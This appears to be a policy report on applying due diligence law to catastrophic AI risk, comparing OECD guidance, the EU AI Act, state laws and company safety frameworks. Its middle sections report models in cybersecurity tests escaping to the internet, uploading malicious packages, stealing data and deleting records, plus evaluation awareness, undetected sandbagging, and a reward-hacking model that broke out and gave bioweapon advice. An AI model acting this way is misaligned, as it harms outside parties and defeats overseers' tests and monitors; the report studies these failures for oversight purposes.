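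The sample may also have raised the figures. Some participants nominated themselves, and people who choose to answer a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. Of the 826 experts invited through channels the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey. Participants rated risks in their own fields, which may especially concern them. Most (79%) came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and add that experts on a subject tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

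Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower numbers, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Those forecasts used a stricter definition of catastrophe, with a threshold of 800 million deaths in one case, so some of the difference is expected. The rest probably reflects real disagreement. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts also disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes are.

The 18 estimates also can't be added together, because one event could belong to several areas. Nobody asked the experts for the chance of at least one catastrophe. Each figure covers the whole world rather than a single developer, so a company would still have to work out how much its own models contribute, which could be far less than 10%.

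This uncertainty matters little for a severity-first ranking, because mass death would come first whether its probability was 10% or 0.01%. It matters a great deal under the EU rule. A developer could not easily exclude catastrophe as too unlikely if the regulator accepted the experts' figures, but would have a better argument for doing so if the regulator preferred the forecasters' figures.

In the survey, dangerous capabilities and false information had nearly the same mean severity (3.49 and 3.44 out of 5), but the experts thought catastrophe was considerably more likely from dangerous capabilities (21.5% against 12.8%). A company that published only the averages would leave out this difference, which is another reason to report the chance of the worst outcomes separately.

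### Would catastrophe crowd out present harm?

If catastrophe always comes first, a developer might spend most of its effort on disasters that may never happen while its products harm people now. Researchers have disagreed about similar priorities for years. Chin cites one work that recommends making catastrophe from superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) a significant research priority. Another argues that resources should go first to addressing the risks of more limited systems, because the dangers of superintelligence are hypothetical.

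Supporters of the second position can point out that present harm is certain. If a developer corrects a biased hiring model, particular people benefit soon, and the company can check this. Money spent on preventing a pandemic may achieve nothing, either because no attack was coming or because the precautions would have failed, and people may never find out which. The people whom AI already harms also often have little power, and they may wait longest for help if companies can always cite a larger danger.

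The argument for ranking catastrophe first is that an unlikely harm can matter more than a certain one. Hazard B will probably not happen this year or next, but a company that ignored it for that reason would be accepting an average of 1,000 deaths a year. A developer can also learn from a biased model and correct it, but may not get a second chance to prevent a pandemic.

For the United Nations, prioritisation sets the order in which a company addresses its adverse impacts. The company remains accountable for all of them, and should turn to the next most severe as soon as it has addressed the worst. When ranking them, it should also consider whether delay would disproportionately hurt vulnerable groups. Minor impacts may become serious if the company neglects them.

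Addressing risks in strict sequence works well when a company can finish the task at hand, such as replacing an unsafe factory roof. But each new AI model may have new capabilities, so a developer may never be able to say that it has addressed catastrophic risk. A strict sequence could then delay action on present harm indefinitely.

The EU's Omnibus I package made this a greater concern. Under a new paragraph in Article 9, a company that has prioritised correctly does not face penalties for "the mere fact of not having addressed a less significant adverse impact". A developer could use its work on reducing biological weapons risk to defend its failure to address discrimination.

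That defence has limits. The European Union allows prioritisation only where a company cannot feasibly address all the impacts at once and in full. A developer with billions in revenue would struggle to show that it could not afford to test for both biological misuse and biased hiring, although it might be short of specialists. The new paragraph in Article 9 also refers only to penalties. The directive's rules on suspending business relationships go further, protecting a company that keeps working with a partner from both penalties and civil liability, as long as its plan to prevent the harm has a reasonable prospect of success. The narrower wording in Article 9 suggests that victims could still sue over a harm that the company had put off addressing.

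The competition for resources is also smaller than it first appears. Saeri and colleagues argue that safeguards in the model itself, such as better alignment and filters on its inputs and outputs, can reduce several risks at once. Storing the weights securely can also protect against many kinds of misuse. But a filter for questions about pathogens doesn't protect a content moderator from exposure to violent material, and the survey's experts thought that some problems, including inequality and concentrated power, would persist despite practical precautions.

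Many present harms are also severe enough to need immediate attention. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal user to end their life puts that life at risk, which alone can make the harm severe under the EU definition. A legislator could therefore require developers to address all severe impacts in parallel and let them rank only the rest. Catastrophic risk would still justify the strictest precautions, but developers could not use it to justify neglecting other severe harms.

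## How would the due diligence cycle work for a dangerous or misaligned model?

A developer could apply the ordinary due diligence cycle to a dangerous or misaligned model, and the leading developers already carry out many of the steps. The main weakness is the evidence from tests, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. It is also unclear whom a company should consult when a harm could reach anyone, and how much danger would oblige it to stop.

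### The OECD's six steps

The most detailed official version of the cycle for AI is the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which the OECD (2026) published in February 2026. It asks companies to:

1. build responsible conduct into their policies and management;
2. identify and assess actual and potential adverse impacts;
3. stop, prevent and mitigate those impacts;
4. track whether the measures work;
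5. communicate what they have done;
6. provide remediation, or cooperate in it, where appropriate.

The guidance is voluntary, and the OECD warns companies not to treat it as a "blueprint for compliance" with due diligence laws. But the guidance lists the matching CSDDD articles beside each step, so a regulator or court looking for a standard of good practice could easily refer to it.

A developer of a general-purpose model may be linked to harm through thousands of customers, and cannot examine them all. The OECD advises such a company to identify the general areas where the risk is greatest and start there, considering both intended use and foreseeable misuse. The OECD's list of potentially high-risk uses begins with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including the ways AI may make it easier to build a weapon.

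If a model presents both an unlikely but very severe risk and a likely but milder one, the OECD says the developer should show that it is monitoring both and can respond to whichever it "considers most significant at that time". This leaves the ranking to the company. It is closer to the EU's rule than to the United Nations guide, because significance depends on both likelihood and severity.

### What civil society groups found missing

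OECD Watch, which represents civil society at the OECD, welcomed the six steps but said the failure to set out AI's many harms to people and the environment was a serious gap. It also wanted a warning about repressive governments as customers.

*‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, by the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD (TUAC), objected to the same omission. The OECD had deliberately taken no position on particular risks so that the guidance wouldn't go out of date. TUAC thought this left "little more than a collection of broadly available information". It also complained that companies need only inform and consult people, not give them a part in decisions. The OECD does suggest letting stakeholders monitor a company's process, but that is much less than a part in its decisions.

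Linis-Dinco, in *Manushya’s Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, rejects the idea of treating human rights violations as risks that a company can manage. The statement also criticises the OECD guidance for excluding hardware supply chains, which the OECD covers separately, and for using no word stronger than "consider" where companies deal with repressive states.

These groups were concerned mainly with present harm, but two of their criticisms also apply to catastrophic risk. The OECD mentions biological weapons but doesn't specify which tests a developer should run or which result should prevent a release. It also tells developers only to "consider" some of the most important precautions, such as releasing a model gradually. Petterson, in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, still recommends the guidance because it covers the entire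 AI value chain. That recommendation seems fair, but someone else has to supply the technical content, such as the tests and the results that should prevent a release.

### A model that could help make a biological weapon

Suppose a developer's staff suspect that a new model could help a novice, someone without training in biology, to make a biological weapon.

The board should already have decided what level of capability would require stricter safeguards and who can block a release. The OECD recommends setting risk thresholds and assigning responsibility at a senior level. The developer could show it had done this with a dated policy and a record of who holds the authority. It would fail if it set the threshold after seeing the test results, or gave the decision to someone whose pay depended on the launch date.

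Biologists and security specialists then work with the developer's staff on a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they lack and how the AI model could supply it. A novice might lack knowledge, a workable plan, or help when an experiment goes wrong. Testers check whether the AI model fills those gaps. A useful experiment is to give some participants the AI model and the internet, give others only the internet, and compare how well the two groups do on harmless tasks that require skills similar to those needed for an attack. The difference between the groups, often called uplift, matters more than how well the AI model answers biology questions.

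The testers should first run these tests with the safeguards switched off. Otherwise they would repeat La Poste's mistake of measuring only the risk that remained after precautions. The OECD also wants companies to check that the tests themselves work. Tests could fall short if the developer relies on exam questions or uses testers who don't know how to get the model's best performance. Even good tests leave room for judgement, since nobody can ethically find out whether a novice would succeed in making a real weapon. The developer should therefore record in advance which results would lead it to restrict the model.

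Senior management can release the model, withhold it, or release it with limits on access or use. Anthropic sells one underlying model as two products, the widely available Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a vendor's summary, when Fable 5's biology or cybersecurity filters flag a question, it passes the question to an older model and tells the user. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of interactions. The evidence at this stage is the written decision and the reasons for it. Releasing a model above the threshold and promising to finish the safeguards later would be a clear failure.

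Engineers then have to make the safeguards hold against someone who keeps trying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, describes a test in which automated attackers probe the model and adapt to its answers. The model passes only if it never gives unsafe help. If a safeguard stopped 99.9% of attempts, and each attempt were independent, it would have about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of stopping 1,000 in a row. A developer that published only the 99.9% figure would give a misleading impression of safety, although it could ban an attacker long before the thousandth attempt.

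The filters are useless if someone steals the weights and runs the model elsewhere. The OECD therefore also recommends securing the weights and looking for threats from the company's own staff. Evidence of security includes the results of attempted break-ins by hired testers, and a developer that had never allowed such tests would have little basis for calling its weights secure.

After release, a monitoring team looks for suspicious use. An attacker may split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions, so the team needs to compare conversations over time. Bike4Mind reports that customers of Fable 5 must accept 30 days of data retention for this purpose. Monitoring reduces users' privacy, which is a human right, so the developer should assess that impact too. Monitoring fails if nobody reads the alerts, so the evidence is a record of the alerts, what staff did about them and how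 quickly.

The developer's public account should include its thresholds, a summary of the test results, its decision and any significant incidents. The OECD also includes attempts to get around the safeguards among the things to report. As in the La Poste case, the developer could keep sensitive details confidential if it identified the risk precisely.

Remediation can include compensation, medical care and shutting down the system, though no remedy would be adequate for mass death. The developer can still plan how to warn health authorities and preserve evidence for investigators. Having no such plan would be a failure even if no attack ever happened.

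### A model that acts against its developer's intentions

A misaligned model can cause harm during the developer's own operations, when there is no customer to monitor and the developer cannot identify in advance who is at risk.

Anthropic discovered such a case in July 2026. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face, so Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. The table below draws on the alignment assessment Anthropic published in September.

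| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Continued; its written reasoning treated the internet as simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Continued; it recognised the company as real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
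| An internal research model | Broke into the systems of an organisation unrelated to the exercise | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth in September |

All four models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercises. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

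The victims of the Mythos 5 incident were hard to identify beforehand. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a company that automatically installs new packages to scan them for malicious code. The model had not chosen this company as a target, and Anthropic could not have known to consult it.

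### Where the fault should have come to light

Anthropic should have caught the problem when it identified risks, because it already had a warning about the behaviour. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions" to achieve a user's goals. But its assessment rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and did not warn of misalignment this severe. Anthropic's tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no permitted solution.

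Anthropic had also paid too little attention to where the tests took place. It had spent much of the spring strengthening its security, and had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it acknowledged that this work had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". Similarly, Yves Rocher examined its suppliers but not its subsidiaries. Anthropic's omission was less complete, because it monitored some high-risk tests in real time and reviewed samples of others afterwards.

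Prevention then failed because Anthropic relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had removed the usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do. Neither company noticed that the internet was accessible, and the prompts did not specify which systems were off limits. Checking the connection before each test would have taken little effort, so a court applying a duty of reasonable measures would probably not excuse the failure to do so.

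Tracking was slow too. Anthropic did not find the January incident until August, and took up to three months to find the other three. Neither of the first two organisations it contacted had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic later tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A second monitor, which blocked dangerous actions, worked reliably. A developer therefore needs to monitor what a model does, such as the connections it opens, as well as the reasons it gives.

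Both developers have since changed their procedures. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, check that each task has a solution, and tell the model what it must not do. It also asks them to monitor the test as it runs and end it if the model goes out of bounds. OpenAI requires its Astra models to pass alignment tests before internal use, gives access to a restricted group first, and monitors all tool use. Staff who receive an alert can stop the work.

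Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, but it tested one possible contributor by deliberately training a model on 80 tasks that the model could pass by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. To satisfy an automated grader, it also gave advice on making biological weapons. The model misbehaved less before this training. The two kinds of catastrophic risk can therefore overlap, and a developer should look for both during training, well before release.

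### Disclosure as the account

Anthropic began its search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It identified three incidents the next day, notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations on 27 July, and gave its first public account of its findings on 30 July.

Some of that first explanation was wrong. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that there had been two alignment problems, recklessness and biased reasoning that favoured evidence that allowed the task to continue. It said it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' stated beliefs.

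Experiments supported the change. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 at points in the original record and altered the evidence it was given. Stronger evidence that the internet was real had little effect on the model's actions until that evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

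An early report followed by a later correction suits due diligence well. If a developer waited two months for a complete explanation before reporting, victims would remain uninformed and other developers wouldn't know to check their own tests. If it never revised its first report, it might repair the test environment but overlook the fault in the model.

But Anthropic investigated itself and decided what to publish. It promised a lightly redacted record of the Mythos 5 incident but withheld the records of the other incidents to protect the organisations involved. It also signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, for an investigation of at least eight weeks. METR would have access to the records, and staff could share confidential information with it. An outside investigation like this provides much better evidence than the company's own account, particularly when the company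 can't choose which records the investigators see.

Frank reporting also carries a legal risk. Anthropic wrote that several extra layers of defence "could have prevented these incidents", a statement that a claimant could use against it. A legislator who wanted frank reports might need to limit their use in lawsuits, though this could make it harder for victims to prove their case.

### When a model recognises a test

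Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It makes a good test result weaker evidence that the model is safe, because a misaligned model could behave well during the test and badly elsewhere.

Suppose an aligned model always behaves well, while a misaligned model misbehaves in half of the tests it does not recognise as tests and in none of the ones it recognises. If the tests are independent, the misaligned model's chance of passing ten in a row is as follows.

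| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance that a misaligned model passes all ten |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.1% |
| Half | 6% |
| 90% | 60% |
| All | 100% |

If a model never recognises that it is being tested, ten passes are strong evidence that it is aligned. If it recognises 90% of tests, a misaligned model would usually pass all ten too, so passing is weak evidence. More tests help only if the model fails to recognise some of them. Otherwise, even a million passes would not distinguish a misaligned model from an aligned one. Bad behaviour in a test is a useful warning however many tests the model recognises.

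Recent models often show signs of this awareness. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found them in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment either way, as quoted by Transformer. The true rate of awareness may be higher, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5's awareness did not always appear in its written reasoning.

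A model that notices it is being tested may be hiding something, or it may be aligned and behaving exactly as it would elsewhere. The developer cannot tell which from the test result alone.

Capability tests have a related problem called sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse than it can. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected, although testers were deliberately pushing it to evade monitoring. A biological weapons test could therefore make a model look safer than it is.

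The Anthropic incidents involved the opposite mistake, with the models attacking real systems that their reasoning described as part of a test. A developer cannot assume that a model will behave well whenever it thinks it is being tested, particularly if the test involves attacking something.

OpenAI acknowledges in the Astra system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It tried to make its tests resemble ordinary work by simulating more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. This is encouraging, but Astra may have recognised that some of the tasks were simulated.

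A court assessing a developer's precautions should therefore give little weight to a list of passed tests alone. It should also ask how often the model detected that it was being tested, and whether the developer's other safeguards would have worked if the model had been misaligned. Isolated computers, limited permissions and the ability to stop a model quickly do not depend on the model being aligned.

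### Whom to consult when everyone is at risk

The OECD defines stakeholders as people or groups whose rights or interests a company's activities could affect. If those activities could contribute to a pandemic, the stakeholders include everyone alive. Where a company cannot consult stakeholders directly, the OECD suggests reasonable alternatives such as consulting independent experts, human rights defenders, trade unions and civil society groups.

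A global risk would affect some people sooner or more severely than others. The operators of a software library may be the first to deal with an escaped model, as PyPI's operators in effect were when their security system removed the malicious package. Hospitals and public health laboratories would be among the first to face an engineered disease. A developer could ask such organisations beforehand what warning they would need and whom to call. Countries with weak health systems also deserve particular attention, since they might suffer most from a pandemic and have little influence over a company in California.

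Independent experts can check whether the developer has missed a route to harm and whether its tests support its conclusions. They need access to the model and the authority to publish criticism. They are less independent than they appear if the developer selects them, pays them and can end their access after a bad report.

Public bodies can contribute information that a company does not have, such as intelligence about people trying to obtain weapons, and can prepare a response. But they may have their own interest in powerful models, and their tests can go wrong too. On 4 August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

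A developer or government could convene a representative panel of ordinary people, chosen partly at random, to advise on how much risk is acceptable in return for a model's benefits, since neither experts nor officials can settle that question. The panel would hear evidence and give reasons for its advice. It would not need the details of dangerous experiments, because experts with permission to see them could explain the results and where they disagree.

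A panel of a hundred people cannot consent on behalf of eight billion, and its organiser can influence the answer by choosing the question and the witnesses. But consultation does not usually require consent, and a panel would still give the developer a view from outside the industry. If TUAC's argument for a share in decisions were applied to catastrophic risk, the panel might also need the power to delay a release.

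The timing of consultation matters as much as the choice of people. The OECD expects a company to consult people before a major decision and to give them truthful, complete and timely information. Showing a panel a finished model the day before its launch would not meet that standard. The developer should also publish the advice it rejected, with its reasons, so that others can see whether consultation changed anything.

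### When a company would have to stop

The OECD advises developers to responsibly stop "development and deployment" when severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, and to resume only when they can sufficiently manage the risks. It also recommends a high bar for returning a model to use after it has proved capable of causing harm, and permanent shutdown if no robust repair exists.

This is easiest to apply to harm in progress. A company whose model is attacking a real organisation should stop the activity at once. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it saw signs of internet access. It also paused higher-risk training for several weeks, and some of it was still on hold at the end of August. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new safeguards.

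How much the developer must stop depends on the cause. If the only fault is an open internet connection, closing it may be enough. If the model behaves recklessly, the danger may appear wherever it has similar freedom, and the developer should also restrict the model's other uses. Anthropic's July explanation supported a narrow pause, but its September findings make a stronger case for a broad one. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to conduct a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are in place. This is less reassuring for Mythos 5, which some partners use without the cybersecurity safeguards.

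The imminence test suits biological misuse poorly. A model may be able to help an attacker for years before anyone attempts an attack, and the developer may have no warning when someone does. If the test were read literally, the developer could release the model because no attack was imminent, and by the time one was, it might be too late to stop it.

A better reading starts from the duty to prevent harm. Usually a developer can choose among several precautions, including a pause. If none of the others is adequate, the developer can prevent the harm only by not releasing the model, so the duty requires it to stop. The same reasoning applies before training. The OECD suggests that a company could train a smaller or weaker model if it is not confident that it can train a safe one at the planned scale.

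A developer is unlikely to judge this well just before a launch, with competitors close behind. The OECD recommends a response plan that specifies which events require action, who decides and how binding the plan is. For a biological risk, the trigger could be testers bypassing the safeguards within a set number of hours. For a misaligned model, it could be any unauthorised connection to an outside system.

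The plan should also cover missing evidence. If the developer has to stop only when tests show danger, it can proceed whenever they show nothing, even if the model detects that it is being tested. For the most severe risks, the developer should instead have to show that its safeguards work before it proceeds.

The OECD tells companies to weigh the downsides of stopping. A delayed model might have helped researchers develop a vaccine or find a security flaw. Pausing tests also leaves a developer with less information about its models. For example, when Anthropic had to suspend outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, it lost one of its ways of learning what the models could do. A developer in that position should also hold back the models until testing can resume.

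## What do frontier AI laws already require, and what would due diligence add?

Frontier AI laws already require developers to carry out much of the due diligence cycle for catastrophic risk. Developers must look for dangerous capabilities, write down how they respond to them and report serious incidents. Due diligence would mainly add duties towards the people at risk and an outside judgement of whether a developer's efforts were good enough. But the AI laws contain technical detail that a general due diligence law lacks.

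Two of the four laws compared here were in force in December 2026:

- The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.
- California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025).
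- New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).
- Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, but its duties on safety frameworks and audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

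Six companies also signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Its first deadlines fall on 31 December.

### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for the largest dangers, meaning significant harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that could spread widely from a highly capable model. The Act presumes a model is that capable if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Company size makes no difference, so a developer too small to be covered by the CSDDD can still have duties under the Act.

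Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to:

- evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and its hardware against intrusion and theft.

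The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A developer can demonstrate compliance with the Act by signing the Code (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). It must then give the AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign still has the duties in Article 55 but must demonstrate compliance in another way.

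Signatories must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others. They define measurable risk tiers in advance and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must normally also have independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

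The Code's deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. It is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

This is already close to due diligence. The largest differences are in the role of outsiders. The developer decides what level of risk is acceptable. It sends its full reports to the AI Office, but the public may get only a summary. Consulting affected communities is one optional way to gather information.

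### Three American states

SB 53 places most of its duties on large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe their approach to ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using a model internally. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

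When the developer releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. About every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. The internal-use summaries are useful because models can do damage before release, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did.

The law does not set a standard for the quality of any of this. The California Assembly staff analysis noted that the law prescribes no standards for what developers disclose. In its findings, the California Legislature said that the law aimed to increase transparency and that safety would also depend on "frontier developers taking due care", but it did not make that care a legal duty. A stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent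 catastrophic harm. That duty resembles the obligation of means in due diligence law.

SB 53's rules on incidents are also narrow. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers four situations:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
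- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

The Claude incidents from Anthropic's cybersecurity tests probably meet none of these conditions. They do not appear to have injured anyone or caused damage near $1 billion, so SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to report them, though it disclosed them publicly anyway. Under a due diligence law, the incident in which Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data could count as an actual adverse impact on privacy, which Anthropic would have to account for however few people it affected.

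New York's law is similar to California's but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, as the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White point out. The final version dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that earlier drafts had included, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Illinois adopted both. Its bill passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the governor signed it in early July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor, with annual audits from 2028. Developers must report incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency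 standards* (2026). The audit is the most important addition, because California relies largely on what developers report about themselves.

### The White House Accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to set up. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and should keep it from accessing outside systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and a committee of independent board members oversees everyone involved. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

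In December the companies agreed that each would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee review by the same date. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A company could hire an auditor on time and receive no findings for a year.

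### The instruments and the cycle compared

The rows in this table follow the OECD's six steps. The entries for New York and Illinois are brief where their laws resemble California's.

| Step | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | White House Accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build into management | Clear responsibilities and resources (Code) | Company describes its own governance; whistleblower protection | Published framework | As California | Internal team and board committee |
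| Identify and assess | Required evaluations; four named risks and a search for others | Company sets its own thresholds and tests | Similar to California | Similar to California | Monitoring of capabilities and alignment |
| Prevent and mitigate | Mitigate systemic risk; proceed only if it is acceptable (Code) | Safeguards the company chooses and must then apply | Similar to California | Similar to California | Controls the company chooses |
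| Track | Repeated assessment; usually outside evaluators (Code) | Annual review of the framework | Similar to California | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Internal checks and external audit |
| Communicate | Reports to the AI Office; incidents in 2 to 15 days (Code) | Public reports; incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if urgent | Public reports; incidents in 72 hours | Public reports; incidents in 72 hours, or 24 if urgent | Timetable for controls; auditors report to the board |
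| Provide remediation | Corrective measures, but no compensation scheme | None | None | None | Repair of faulty controls only |

The last row is nearly empty. The Accord uses the word "remediated", but for problems in a company's controls rather than harm to people.

### What the companies' own frameworks promise

California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, so the law's effect depends heavily on what the framework promises. Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of twelve companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and gave lower marks to phrases such as "we may consider" than to firm promises. One researcher scored governance,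 another scored the other three areas, and two more reviewed the results for consistency.

The median was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

To find out what was feasible, the researchers took the best score any company had achieved on each criterion and combined them. A company that adopted every peer's best practice would score 54%, three times the median. (A results table in the same paper gives 51%, because it uses a lower ceiling for risk analysis.)

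| Area | Median | All peers' best practices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could adopt one another's practices without new science. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Risk analysis is harder, since even the best practices combined score only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

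These scores measure companies' documents rather than their behaviour. A company that made detailed promises and broke them would score well, and a short framework would score badly even if the company's staff were careful. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding for a young industry. SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

Some of the frameworks have changed since the study, which covered Anthropic's May 2025 policy, for example, but not its February 2026 replacement. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks, but that these still had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to make decisions.

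Vague frameworks are hard to enforce. If a developer promises to "consider" a pause "as appropriate", California's attorney general would struggle to prove that it failed to comply. A law that only holds companies to their own commitments may even encourage them to make weaker ones. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, although California now requires them to explain material changes.

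### What due diligence would add

In the La Poste case, French judges could order the company to improve an inadequate plan. A court with the same power over a developer could reject a framework that set no real thresholds, even if the developer had fully complied with it.

Due diligence would also let outsiders bring such a claim before anyone was hurt. In California, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties in SB 53. Illinois's law creates no private right of action, and neither does New York's, according to IRMI, a publisher of risk and insurance guidance. Members of the public can report an incident to the authorities in California and New York but cannot force them to act. The EU is a partial exception, because recognised consumer organisations can seek an injunction over breaches of the AI Act that could harm consumers collectively. An association founded to prevent pandemics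 might not qualify as one.

Consultation and remediation would be new duties almost everywhere. Remediation might, for example, require a developer to set money aside for victims. Neither duty needs advanced science, and the AI laws seem to omit them more because of their focus on transparency than because of any technical obstacle.

The AI laws do not require a developer to rank its risks by the harm they would do to people. Under SB 53, property damage alone can make a risk count as catastrophic. Stelling and colleagues found that no company published severity or probability scores for its risk models, and that most did not explain why they had left certain risks out. Yves Rocher lost in court partly because it had left a category off its risk map. Cohere's framework excludes radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating models because Cohere considers research on them immature. Under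 a due diligence law, that reason might justify ranking these risks low, but probably not leaving them out.

A single due diligence process could also cover harms as different as a biased hiring tool and a biological weapon. Some companies' safety frameworks are already broad. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes Nvidia's and Cohere's as emphasising the risks of particular uses rather than catastrophe alone. But a broad framework can lack detail on catastrophic risk. Both companies scored below the median when Stelling and colleagues assessed frameworks for detailed plans on it.

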